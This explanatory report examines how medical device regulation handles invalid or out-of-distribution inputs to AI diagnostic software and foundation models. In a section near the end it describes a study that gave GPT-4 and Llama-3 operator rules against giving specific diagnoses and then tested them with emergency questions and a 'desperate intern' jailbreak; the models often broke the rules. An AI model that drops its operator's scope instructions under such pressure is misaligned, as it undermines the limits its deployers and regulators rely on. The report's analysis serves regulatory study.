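# How medical device regulation handles out-of-distribution inputs to general-purpose AI models

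## What makes an input invalid for a medical device?

Governments use medical device regulation to decide which products for diagnosing or treating disease companies may sell, and on what evidence. These rules cover software as well as scanners and implants. A regulator authorises a diagnostic program for a stated use, which normally specifies the kind of image or signal the program takes and often the kind of patient. In daily use, the program also receives files that don't fit that description, such as a scan of the wrong body part, a scan of a child instead of an adult, or a failed scan. Engineers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data developers used to build and test the model. Narrow AI programs have always had trouble with such inputs, and the problem is greater for general-purpose models, which accept almost any text or image and nearly always produce an answer.

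### Regulated software and its routes to market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its web page *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* uses the definition from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Under that definition, software as a medical device is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. This includes a program that reads X-rays on an ordinary hospital server, but not the control software inside the X-ray machine or software that a factory uses to make devices. Jurisdictions now interpret the term differently, and IMDRF (2025) uses "medical device software" as an umbrella term.

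Whether a product counts as a device depends on its *intended use*, meaning the use the manufacturer intends, as shown by its claims and labelling. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a discussion paper for the agency's outside advisers, explains that the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices pose the least risk and mostly go on sale without prior review. Class II devices may have to meet *special controls*, which are binding conditions for one type of device, such as a required test or a warning in the labelling. Class III devices pose the most risk and generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Low and moderate risk devices have two less demanding routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent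 to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which, if granted, creates a new device type that later products can cite as their predicate.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The few De Novo grants affect many later devices, because 22 of them opened product categories in which the FDA later issued 181 clearances. If the FDA attaches a special control about unusable images to a De Novo grant, every later device of that type has to meet it too.

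Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer declares that a product meets the legal requirements and puts the CE mark on it, and no central agency authorises devices. For products above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a *notified body*, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The European term for intended use is *intended purpose*, and it too can be quite specific. According to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025), the MDR certificate for Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays, covers patients aged 14 and over.

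### Five inputs to one device

Suppose a company sells a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and labels it for adults. In the course of a week a hospital sends it:

- (a) a good film of an adult's chest;
- (b) an underexposed film of an adult's chest;
- (c) a good film of a six-year-old's chest;
- (d) a film of a knee;
- (e) a completely black image or, after some fault in the network, no image at all.

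A knee radiograph could plausibly reach a chest X-ray program, because staff label and file radiographs partly by hand. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) point out in *A knee cannot have lung disease* that mix-ups can happen when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. If the program also sets the order in which a radiologist reads the films, a false alarm on a knee can delay the reading for a patient with a collapsed lung.

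Each of the last four inputs has a different problem. An *out-of-distribution* input differs from the developers' data. An *out-of-scope* input falls outside the labelled use, whatever the developers' data contained. A *low-quality* input is the right kind of image but was badly taken. A *degenerate* input cannot support any answer, whether from a program or a radiologist.

| Input | Unlike the development data? | Outside the label? | Could a radiologist judge pneumonia from it? |
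| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good adult film | No | No | Yes |
| Underexposed adult film | Depends on whether the developers kept such films | Only if the label sets an image standard | Sometimes |
| Child's film | Yes, if the developers used only adults | Yes | Yes |
| Knee film | Yes | Yes | No, though it shows plenty about the knee |
| Black or missing image | Almost always | Yes | No |

The child's film is hard to classify as invalid, because a program may handle it well. Lunit's developers trained their program on 262,445 adult films. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 958 chest films of children aged 2 to 14 from one German hospital, and it separated films with a relevant finding from films without one with an AUC of 0.94. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is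 perfect.) At the adult cut-off, the program correctly passed 90.3% of the films without disease in children aged seven and over, but only 74% in those under seven, possibly because the thymus, a gland in the chest, can look like an enlarged heart in small children. Raising the cut-off for all the children from 15 to 44.5, on the program's 100-point scale, increased the share of disease-free films it correctly passed from 82.3% to 92.4%, but reduced the share of diseased films it caught from 87.5% to 80%. The researchers chose the new cut-off using the same films they tested it on, which makes it look slightly better than it is. They had also excluded 42 poor-quality films and all children under two.

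A program that refused every child's film would discard much sound output, but accepting those films would mean using it on patients for whom no notified body had checked it. Either choice is defensible, and a manufacturer can't decide between them on the AUC alone.

An input can also be within the device's label but outside the model's training data. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, used frontal chest X-rays showing ten lung conditions as training data and held back X-rays showing four others, including pneumothorax (air around the lung, which makes it collapse). A label for adult chest X-rays covers a sharp X-ray of an adult with pneumothorax, but a model that wasn't trained on the condition may produce any output. X-rays showing the held-back conditions were also the hardest invalid inputs to detect. Cao and colleagues divide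 bad medical inputs into images unrelated to the task, incorrectly prepared images, and images missing from the training data because of selection bias. They count children's chest X-rays and side views as incorrectly prepared. That may be adequate for a benchmark, but it would confuse a regulator, because a six-year-old's X-ray can be correctly prepared and be invalid only because the label is limited to adults.

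The label often doesn't make clear whether an input is valid. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the indications for 948 AI devices on the FDA's list and found no mention of age in 565 of them. For those devices, it is unclear whether a child's X-ray is in scope, and an engineer writing an age check would have no age limit to use.

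### Why an ordinary classifier answers everything

A program trained only on chest images to detect pneumonia will generally classify an image of a knee too, mostly because the same arithmetic works on both. An image classifier first resizes the picture and turns it into a grid of numbers, one or more for each point. Layers of multiplication and addition then reduce the grid to one raw score per class, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The last step, the *softmax*, raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the raw scores are 2 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so pneumonia gets 7.39 divided by 8.39, or about 88%.

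The two shares have to add up to 100%, so the program cannot give a low share to both classes, which is what one would want for a knee. Only the gap between the raw scores counts, too. Scores of 12 and 10 give 88%, and so do scores of −8 and −10, even though a human might well read the last pair as "this resembles neither". If the knee film happens to produce a gap of 2, the screen shows an 88% chance of pneumonia, just as it would for a chest. Equal scores give 50% each, which is the nearest a two-class softmax gets to a shrug, but a difficult chest film can produce that as well. A black image is a grid of zeros, and the network still turns it into two scores. (With no image at all, ordinary software will usually stop with an error, which for once is the right behaviour.)

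The softmax is only part of the problem, because many medical models don't use one. A patient can have several lung diseases at once, so the version of CheXnet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, that Wollek and colleagues trained gives each disease a separate probability, and these need not sum to 1. Such a model could score a knee low on every disease. Wollek and colleagues tested it on 3,860 films from each of three collections, one of assorted body parts, one of arms and shoulders and one of children's hands, and reported that it classified every film as lung disease. But their baseline could not reject an image, so a 100% error rate at rejecting was more or less built in. The network's highest raw score helped somewhat to distinguish chests from other images, with an average AUC of 0.73, but the baseline didn't use it. They explain that a model trained only on chests learns to tell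 diseases apart given a chest, and has no reason to learn what a chest is.

Models that predict a quantity instead of a class behave the same way. *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* (Yi, Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested a free web application that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the left hand. The application's network had won a 2017 competition with an average error of about four months. The researchers gave it 50 hand X-rays and 350 unsuitable images of elbows, adult chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. It returned an age for all 400 without a warning. Even for 50 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, the average estimate was 11.2 years. The company also had a commercial version, which the researchers did not test. That version may have had an *input gate* (a check that runs before or beside the main model and blocks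 or flags unsuitable inputs).

A fixed list of possible answers distorts the output in a less obvious way. In Agarwal and colleagues' Freiburg study of children, the program marked the right spot, with a score of 73%, on the film of a ten-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib. It had no label for a rib tumour, so it applied the nearest ones it had, which were consolidation, fibrosis and nodule. Someone who read only those labels, without seeing the useful mark on the film, would look for lung disease.

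The cases above each involve a single odd input. In *data drift*, the whole stream of inputs changes after a device goes into use, which can reduce its performance. FDA lists changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods as causes. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts serving an older population, each film might still look ordinary, so a check on individual images could pass every one while the error rate rises. Conversely, one knee X-ray among ten thousand chest X-rays will not noticeably change a monthly average, though it may matter a great deal to the patient.

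### What a foundation model adds

A *foundation model* is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The FDA adds that such a model may do things nobody specifically built or trained it to do. In November 2024, the agency convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee for the first time to discuss devices that rely on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In its discussion paper for that meeting, which has no legal force, the FDA openly acknowledges the difficulties these devices pose.

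Open-ended input bears most directly on the five films. The pneumonia program takes one picture, but a device built on a foundation model may take a picture, a typed request, laboratory values and a description of the patient, in combinations that never came up during development. FDA concedes that it is "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", and adds that a slight change of wording can change the response. *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (Garcia and Badano, 2024) also uses a chest film as its example, with a written instruction to generate a radiology report. The instruction makes a new kind of bad input possible. If a doctor asks the model to describe the pneumonia on a film that shows none, the picture is fine but the request is not. The problem of the missing image also gets worse. A classifier with no picture has nothing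 to compute, but a language model still has the words "write a report on this chest X-ray", which are valid input, so it can still write the report.

It is harder to decide which inputs are invalid when the same model can do many tasks. A general model could correctly interpret an image of a knee, but whether it should do so inside a device for lungs depends on what the manufacturer has claimed and built. FDA is as concerned about the output here as the input. In one of its examples, a tool summarises a conversation between doctor and patient. If the tool invents a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it is in effect diagnosing, which is a different function with different risks, even though the input was entirely in scope. A classifier with two possible answers can't change function in this way, even when its answer is wrong.

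Fluent output can also hide an invalid input. Wollek and colleagues note that their classifier's false positives on hands and elbows would be obvious to a human observer, which offers some protection. A generative model can return a full report in the usual phrases, with remarks on the heart and ribs, that reads the same whether or not the film supported it. FDA calls false content of this kind *hallucination* and singles out the cases that look authentic to users. The underexposed film is probably more dangerous in this respect than the knee, because a doctor who glances at it sees a chest and a plausible report about a chest.

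The last difficulty is that the company selling the device usually did not make the model. It may be unable to find out what data went into the model or when the developer will change it, yet it remains responsible for the device's safety, as the FDA already holds for other third-party software. The term "out-of-distribution" also becomes harder to apply, because it means unlike the development data, and the device maker may not know what those data were. According to the FDA, the datasets are often so large that even the model's developers cannot know everything in them. Nobody can then say with confidence whether a child's chest X-ray is out-of-distribution. Without knowing the training data, though, anyone can still check the X-ray against a label that gives an age, or recognize that a black image is degenerate.

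FDA also thought that a generative AI device would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from an older device without generative AI, even if both had the same intended use. If so, the older device could not serve as a predicate under the test for substantial equivalence.

Garcia and Badano, who work in the FDA's device laboratories, listed seven challenges. The first was the difficulty of defining a product's scope, for example because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. The second was foundation models outside the device maker's control. The other five were overseeing systems that adapt, identifying hallucinations, ensuring test data is adequate, monitoring devices in real use, and being open with users.

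The advisers responded mainly by asking for disclosure. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) record a recommendation that manufacturers tell the agency about any constraints on a device's inputs and outputs, its known or potential failure modes, and how often it hallucinates. Committee member Thomas Radman asked whether generative devices should have unbounded outputs at all, or narrower ones. Noah Zimmerman, who spoke in the public session, replied that either could work, depending on the intended use.

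## How does intended use limit what a device may be given?

Under US and European law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical use. A meat thermometer, for example, would become a device if its maker sold it for checking fevers. Neither legal system lists the files that a diagnostic program must refuse. Instead, a regulator or notified body assesses the program for the use the company claims, and any input outside that use is not covered by the assessment.

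### How regulators establish intent

Section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended, among other things, for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA explains "intended" in *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, 2021). The test is the *objective intent* of the people responsible for the labelling, which the agency infers from what they say and do. Labelling claims, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it all count as evidence. The company's knowledge that people use the product for an unlabelled purpose can also count.

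The wording about design dates from 2021. The law firm briefing *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (Sidley, 2021) quotes the FDA's explanation that the new wording reflected its longstanding policy, and that a product's characteristics can help show that it is a device. An upload button marked "X-ray" would be such evidence, regardless of the company's terms of service.

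The European definition is narrower. Under Article 2(12) of the MDR, a device's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and statements, and in the clinical evaluation (its documented review of the clinical evidence). The definition doesn't include the device's design or known use. One of the MDR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. On paper, a manufacturer therefore has more control over its intended purpose in Europe than over its intended use in the United States, though it can't state a narrow purpose on the label and advertise a broader one.

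Someone other than the original manufacturer can create a new intended use. Under the US regulation, a distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labelling for it. Article 16 of the MDR places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market. These rules are harder to apply to a hospital that rewrites a language model's instructions for its own clinics than to a distributor who relabels a box. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a US trade body, told the FDA that healthcare providers often tailor prompts and templates, and that it is unclear when such changes stay within the intended use and when they make the customer a manufacturer. It asked the agency for definitions in "clear, testable terms", including how far users may tailor a product without expanding its intended use.

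### Indications and off-label use

A device's *indications for use* narrow its intended use to particular conditions and patients. The intended use of the pneumonia program might be to help doctors detect disease on X-rays. Its indications might limit that to frontal chest X-rays of adults with suspected pneumonia, reviewed by a radiologist in a hospital. Each phrase puts some inputs out of scope. "Adults" excludes the six-year-old's film. "Frontal chest X-rays" excludes the knee X-ray, and also a CT scan of an adult with pneumonia. "A radiologist in a hospital" excludes a parent with a phone, even if the parent uploads a perfect adult film. The underexposed film stays in scope because the indications set no standard for image quality.

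Indications restrict the manufacturer much more than the doctor. Section 1006 of the US statute preserves a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Use outside the indications is called *off-label* use. It exists partly because labels lag behind evidence, and because a manufacturer may never find it worth the money to seek an indication for children. A radiologist who had read Agarwal and colleagues' results on children's films might reasonably decide to run a ten-year-old's film through a program indicated only for adults. Device law would not forbid this, although the radiologist could still be liable for negligence if the decision was careless. The MDR also mainly regulates the people who make and supply devices, and leaves clinical practice largely to national law.

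If a company merely learns that radiologists are sending its device children's films, that knowledge alone does not show that it intends the new use. The Code of Federal Regulations gives this protection to firms whose authorised devices health professionals use in an unapproved way. But if the company's sales staff hand out a table of cut-off scores for children, the company has made a claim about that use and needs authorisation for it.

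Off-label use makes sense when a professional knows the label and has a reason to depart from it. But imaging software often runs automatically on whatever the hospital's system sends. If a knee X-ray reaches a program for detecting pneumonia, nobody has decided to use the program off-label, and people may not notice.

### When the input decides whether software is a device

For some software, the kind of input settles whether the FDA has authority over it at all. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the device definition. One exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E), covers certain clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide about a patient's care. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

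1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
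4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published its interpretation of these criteria in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a somewhat looser version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it is the best available evidence of how the agency will treat a given product.

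The first criterion is strictest for imaging. Software that measures, enhances or interprets a medical image for a medical purpose remains a device, even if its output is modest. A picture taken for another reason becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a holiday photograph qualifies if a program checks it for skin cancer. For signals, the FDA draws the line by how often the measurement is taken. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

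Under the second criterion, the FDA accepts inputs such as symptoms, discharge summaries and certain test results if well-understood and accepted sources support their relevance to the patient's care. General medical information must be independently verified as accurate and free of material omissions. A company would struggle to show this for a foundation model whose medical knowledge comes from training text nobody has fully checked.

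The third criterion changed most in 2026. The FDA still holds that software fails it by giving one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning the product is legally a device but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the urgency of a decision no longer matters under the third criterion. It still matters under the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the software's reasoning.

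The fourth criterion deals directly with bad inputs. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs the software needs, explain how to obtain them and state data quality requirements. The output should also alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one example, software suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was absent from the patient's record. In another, it reports how many days of step counts are missing for a patient with lung disease. The FDA therefore expects software to report gaps in its inputs if it is to stay outside device regulation.

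The guidance's examples show how much depends on the input. Those in the "not a device" rows must also meet the fourth criterion.

| What the software reads | What it gives the professional | FDA's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A radiologist's written findings | A draft summary with one diagnostic recommendation | Enforcement discretion |
| The same findings, plus the image | The same summary, with findings or measurements taken from the image | Device |
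| Laboratory glucose results and a pre-diabetes diagnosis | A list of possible next steps | Not a device |
| Output from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes | An alert about possible low blood sugar | Device |
| Age and average daily steps of a patient with lung disease | A list of follow-up options | Not a device |
| Five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor | A recommendation for follow-up testing | Device |

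The first two rows matter most for a foundation model. A doctor can paste a radiologist's report into a chat window and ask for a summary, then attach the X-ray and ask whether the report missed anything. The software is the same for both requests, but the second is a use that the FDA would regulate. A narrow program usually takes one type of input, so its maker knows in advance whether the FDA would regulate it. The maker of a general model could argue that it intends the model only for text, but that argument would be weaker if the product accepted X-rays with no warning, because design is evidence of intent.

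The type of input is also a crude measure of risk. A bad antibiotic recommendation based on typed symptoms can hurt a patient as much as a misread X-ray. The FDA partly makes up for this with the other three criteria, but Congress put images and signals in a separate category, and the agency can't remove them from it by guidance.

### Can a disclaimer keep a chatbot out?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using medical records that users upload. The same month, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which lets subscribers connect laboratory results, health records and data from wearables. Both companies say their products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment and disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. If intended use depends on the maker's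 intention, and the maker has written that it intends no medical use, the product would seem not to be a device.

That argument has some support in the FDA's own writing. In a 2024 discussion paper for its advisers, the FDA said that foundation models are not generally intended for use as devices. The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded to the FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supported the FDA's idea of grading devices by their independence and the harm an error could do, but insisted that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, warned that the FDA's approach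 could cover chatbots that people find useful for their wellbeing.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two students published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues the opposite. It starts from the rule that one function with a diagnostic use can bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle. Because the agency may look beyond promotional material, it can also consider what OpenAI knows about its customers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they routinely ask health questions. The article argues that if the product has no guardrails to stop people seeking a diagnosis, their absence is a deliberate design choice. It concludes that the product's intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, regardless of the disclaimer.

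The point about guardrails is the weakest part of this case, because search engines also let people look up a lump and few would call them medical devices. Other evidence is harder for the companies to dismiss. By OpenAI's own count, reported in pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal*, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of those questions must be about diet or sleep, but Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) noted that the new features formalise existing habits, including uploading test results and asking about symptoms. Building features for those habits is stronger evidence of intent than only knowing about them.

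The proviso that protects the maker of the pneumonia program would not protect the maker of a consumer chatbot. It covers a device that is already authorised or exempt and is used by health professionals, whereas a consumer chatbot typically has no device authorisation and its users are mostly patients. The FDA could therefore treat OpenAI's knowledge of how people use ChatGPT as evidence of intent, though the regulation does not require it to. A disclaimer is also evidence, and its weight should depend on the rest of the product. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes an "AI doctor" from Doctronic that discusses symptoms with users and suggests diagnoses. A disclaimer would carry much less weight there than on a general chatbot that is occasionally asked about a cough.

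The decision support exclusion does not apply to consumer chatbots, because it covers only software for health professionals. The FDA's January guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as meeting the definition of a device. Yet Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a different impression when he discussed the new policy on television that month. He said the agency was not going to "outrun that lion", referring to services such as ChatGPT and Google that only supply information, according to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he named one stipulation, that companies must not claim their product is "medical grade".

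Makary's remarks are compatible with the guidance only if a chatbot gives information and not recommendations, and that distinction is hard to maintain when a user uploads her own blood results and asks what to do about them. His test also considers only claims, although the FDA's regulation admits several other kinds of evidence. He made the remarks in a television interview, which is not agency policy, and he has since left the FDA. In July, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* that the acting commissioner had disowned some policies Makary had set out in medical journals. Those policies concerned cancer trials and personalised medicines, so the FDA's position on chatbots did not formally change. After the August paper, the trade publication MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview. It also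 quoted a lawyer, Suzanne Levy Friedman, who said that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

Regulators elsewhere have been warier, or at least companies have expected them to be. OpenAI confirmed in January that it would not offer ChatGPT Health in the UK or the EU until it had completed additional compliance measures (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*). The European definition of a device depends heavily on the manufacturer's own words, but these include promotional statements, so advertising help with test results may be enough to raise the question of whether a product is a device. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, told Information Age that it routinely monitors new products that may meet its definition of a device and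 may ask their owners for more information (*Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*).

Some critics doubt that intended use is the right test for a product like this. Drawing on research into people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argued in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that such everyday use complicates the traditional idea of intended use. A user may start by talking about a bad day at work and be describing suicidal thoughts an hour later, without ever choosing to open a medical product. Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Companies' claims would then no longer trigger regulation, and it is not obvious where the FDA's oversight would end. According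 to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA's August paper lists unclear intended-use boundaries among the risks of generative AI.

### Telling a model to stay within bounds

The simplest way for a company to keep its chatbot outside the device definition would be to instruct the chatbot to stay outside it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether this works in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 the role of a decision support tool without FDA authorisation in a doctor's office. The prompt said that the model could only support or offer recommendations to a health professional, and that its advice could not replace or direct the professional's judgment. It added that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break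 these rules, especially in an emergency.

Each conversation then had three requests. The first was a question about preventive care, and the second concerned an emergency suited to the clinic: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), acute stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do, which the researchers designed as a *jailbreak*, an attempt to talk a model out of its instructions. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 answers per model for each type of request. They then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

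The table gives the share of final answers that contained device-like advice.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models could evidently follow the rules when little was at stake, although Llama-3 began to break them in four of its preventive care answers before replacing the text with an apology. In an emergency, GPT-4 broke them every time, and the 48 examples did not change either model's overall rate. The intern's plea was hardly needed to elicit device-like advice. It followed the emergency question in the same conversation, and with the short prompt both models gave less device-like advice in response to the plea than to the question. The difference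 between the prompts is less certain, because GPT-4's fall from 80% to 68% amounts to only three answers out of 25.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. This seems inconsistent with their list of selected recommendations, which includes Llama-3's suggestions of aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Much of the other advice was sound, such as giving naloxone for the overdose, and a model that withheld that advice to protect its regulatory status would hardly be safer for the patient. The experiment measured whether the models stayed in scope, which does not show whether their advice was correct.

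The result also does not make GPT-4 a medical device. The researchers classified outputs, but legal status depends on intended use, and they list as a limitation that they tested the models on a task outside their stated use. They also tested prompts alone, without a separate filter on inputs or outputs. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The FDA's revised guidance would probably not have exempted the emergency answers from enforcement. Software that gives a single recommendation can now be exempt, but only if it meets the other criteria, and software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth.

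Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that medical disclaimers became rarer in the answers of successive generations of models from 2022 to 2025. They tested the models on medical questions and images, including 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays. A company can thus keep a disclaimer in its terms of service while its users see fewer disclaimers beside the answers they act on.

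Weissman and colleagues point out that a language model the FDA has authorised for one indication could still receive questions about almost anything else, and might answer them well. They call for technical methods that hold a model to its approved indication. They suggest that the FDA might instead need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support, but admit that nobody knows how best to evaluate a device with so broad a use. The FDA has likewise said that if the limits of a device's output are uncertain, the agency may be unable to confirm the bounds of its intended use, which makes it hard to decide the device's risk class.

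Suppose the pneumonia program now runs on a foundation model, and its maker has clearance for adult chest films and advertises nothing else. A nurse uploads the six-year-old's film or asks about a rash. The maker has kept to its intended use, and the nurse's request is off-label at worst. The model still answers, because an intended use limits what the company may claim and does not require the software to check a patient's age or decline a question. Any duty to build such a check has to come from other rules, such as those requiring manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

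## What does the FDA ask manufacturers to do about bad inputs?

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft guidance, 7 January 2025) gives the fullest account of what the agency expects. It describes what manufacturers should submit when they apply to market a device whose software uses an AI model, which includes both the pneumonia program and a device built on a foundation model. The advice on bad inputs is spread across the parts of a submission, from the device description to the cybersecurity file, rather than collected in one chapter.

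In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and a draft carries even less weight. FDA's device centre, CDRH, put finalising this draft on its B-list for fiscal 2026 (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). It issues B-list documents "as resources permit" (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*), and the year ended without a final version. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved the document up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The same list includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI, the subject of the discussion paper that FDA (2026) issued in August.

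The text has therefore not changed since January 2025, although the quality rules it refers to changed in February 2026. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow it, because the FDA based it on experience reviewing AI devices and the agency's reviewers can ask for more information.

### Describing the inputs

The FDA wants the manufacturer's device description to state what goes into the device, whether a person or another system enters it, and which input equipment and acquisition protocols (procedures for taking the image or signal) are compatible. For the pneumonia program, the inputs might be frontal chest films from named X-ray machines, which the hospital's image archive sends automatically. The manufacturer should also describe anything a user can configure, including quality indicators that the user can turn off. For example, a hospital may turn off the poor-image warning if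 staff find it annoying.

Much of the same information goes into the labelling, along with instructions for preparing the input data and making sure they are compatible and appropriate. The FDA gives the example of a field called "sex", which may hold sex at birth in the manufacturer's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's. Such an input would pass any format check, so only someone who knew both definitions could spot the error.

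The FDA's labelling advice on lost inputs fits older software better than foundation models. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain the effect of lost inputs in systems where the loss "may prevent the AI-enabled device from generating an output". A language model can still produce a report without its image, which is more dangerous than producing no output, but its maker could read the sentence literally and conclude that it doesn't apply.

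The FDA also asks manufacturers to list all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. For instance, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may want to know that when the device suggests that diagnosis. The FDA offers an optional format for this, the *model card*, a short structured summary of a model. Its suggested contents include failure modes and known circumstances in which the input will not match the data used in development and validation. A company that rents a foundation model can't easily list those circumstances, as a company that trained its own model can. It would have similar trouble with another suggested item, the dataset behind any pre-trained model it uses.

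### Checking and testing the inputs

Manufacturers should describe an input gate in the model description, where the FDA asks for "any quality control criteria or algorithms" applied to the input data, including those that use AI or were bought from another company. The manufacturer should also explain how the quality measures suit the intended patients and setting. For example, a gate tuned on films from a large hospital might reject too many films from a small clinic's portable machine.

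The FDA says developers may clean their training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records. But they should process test data only in ways that represent the data the model will receive in use, and any exclusions should match a step in the finished device. If the maker of the pneumonia program deletes every black image from its test set by hand but ships the program without a gate, it will have measured accuracy on cleaner images than hospitals will send. Leaving out poor-quality films, as Agarwal and colleagues did, is normal in research, but a manufacturer that does the same should be able to show that its device also rejects such films.

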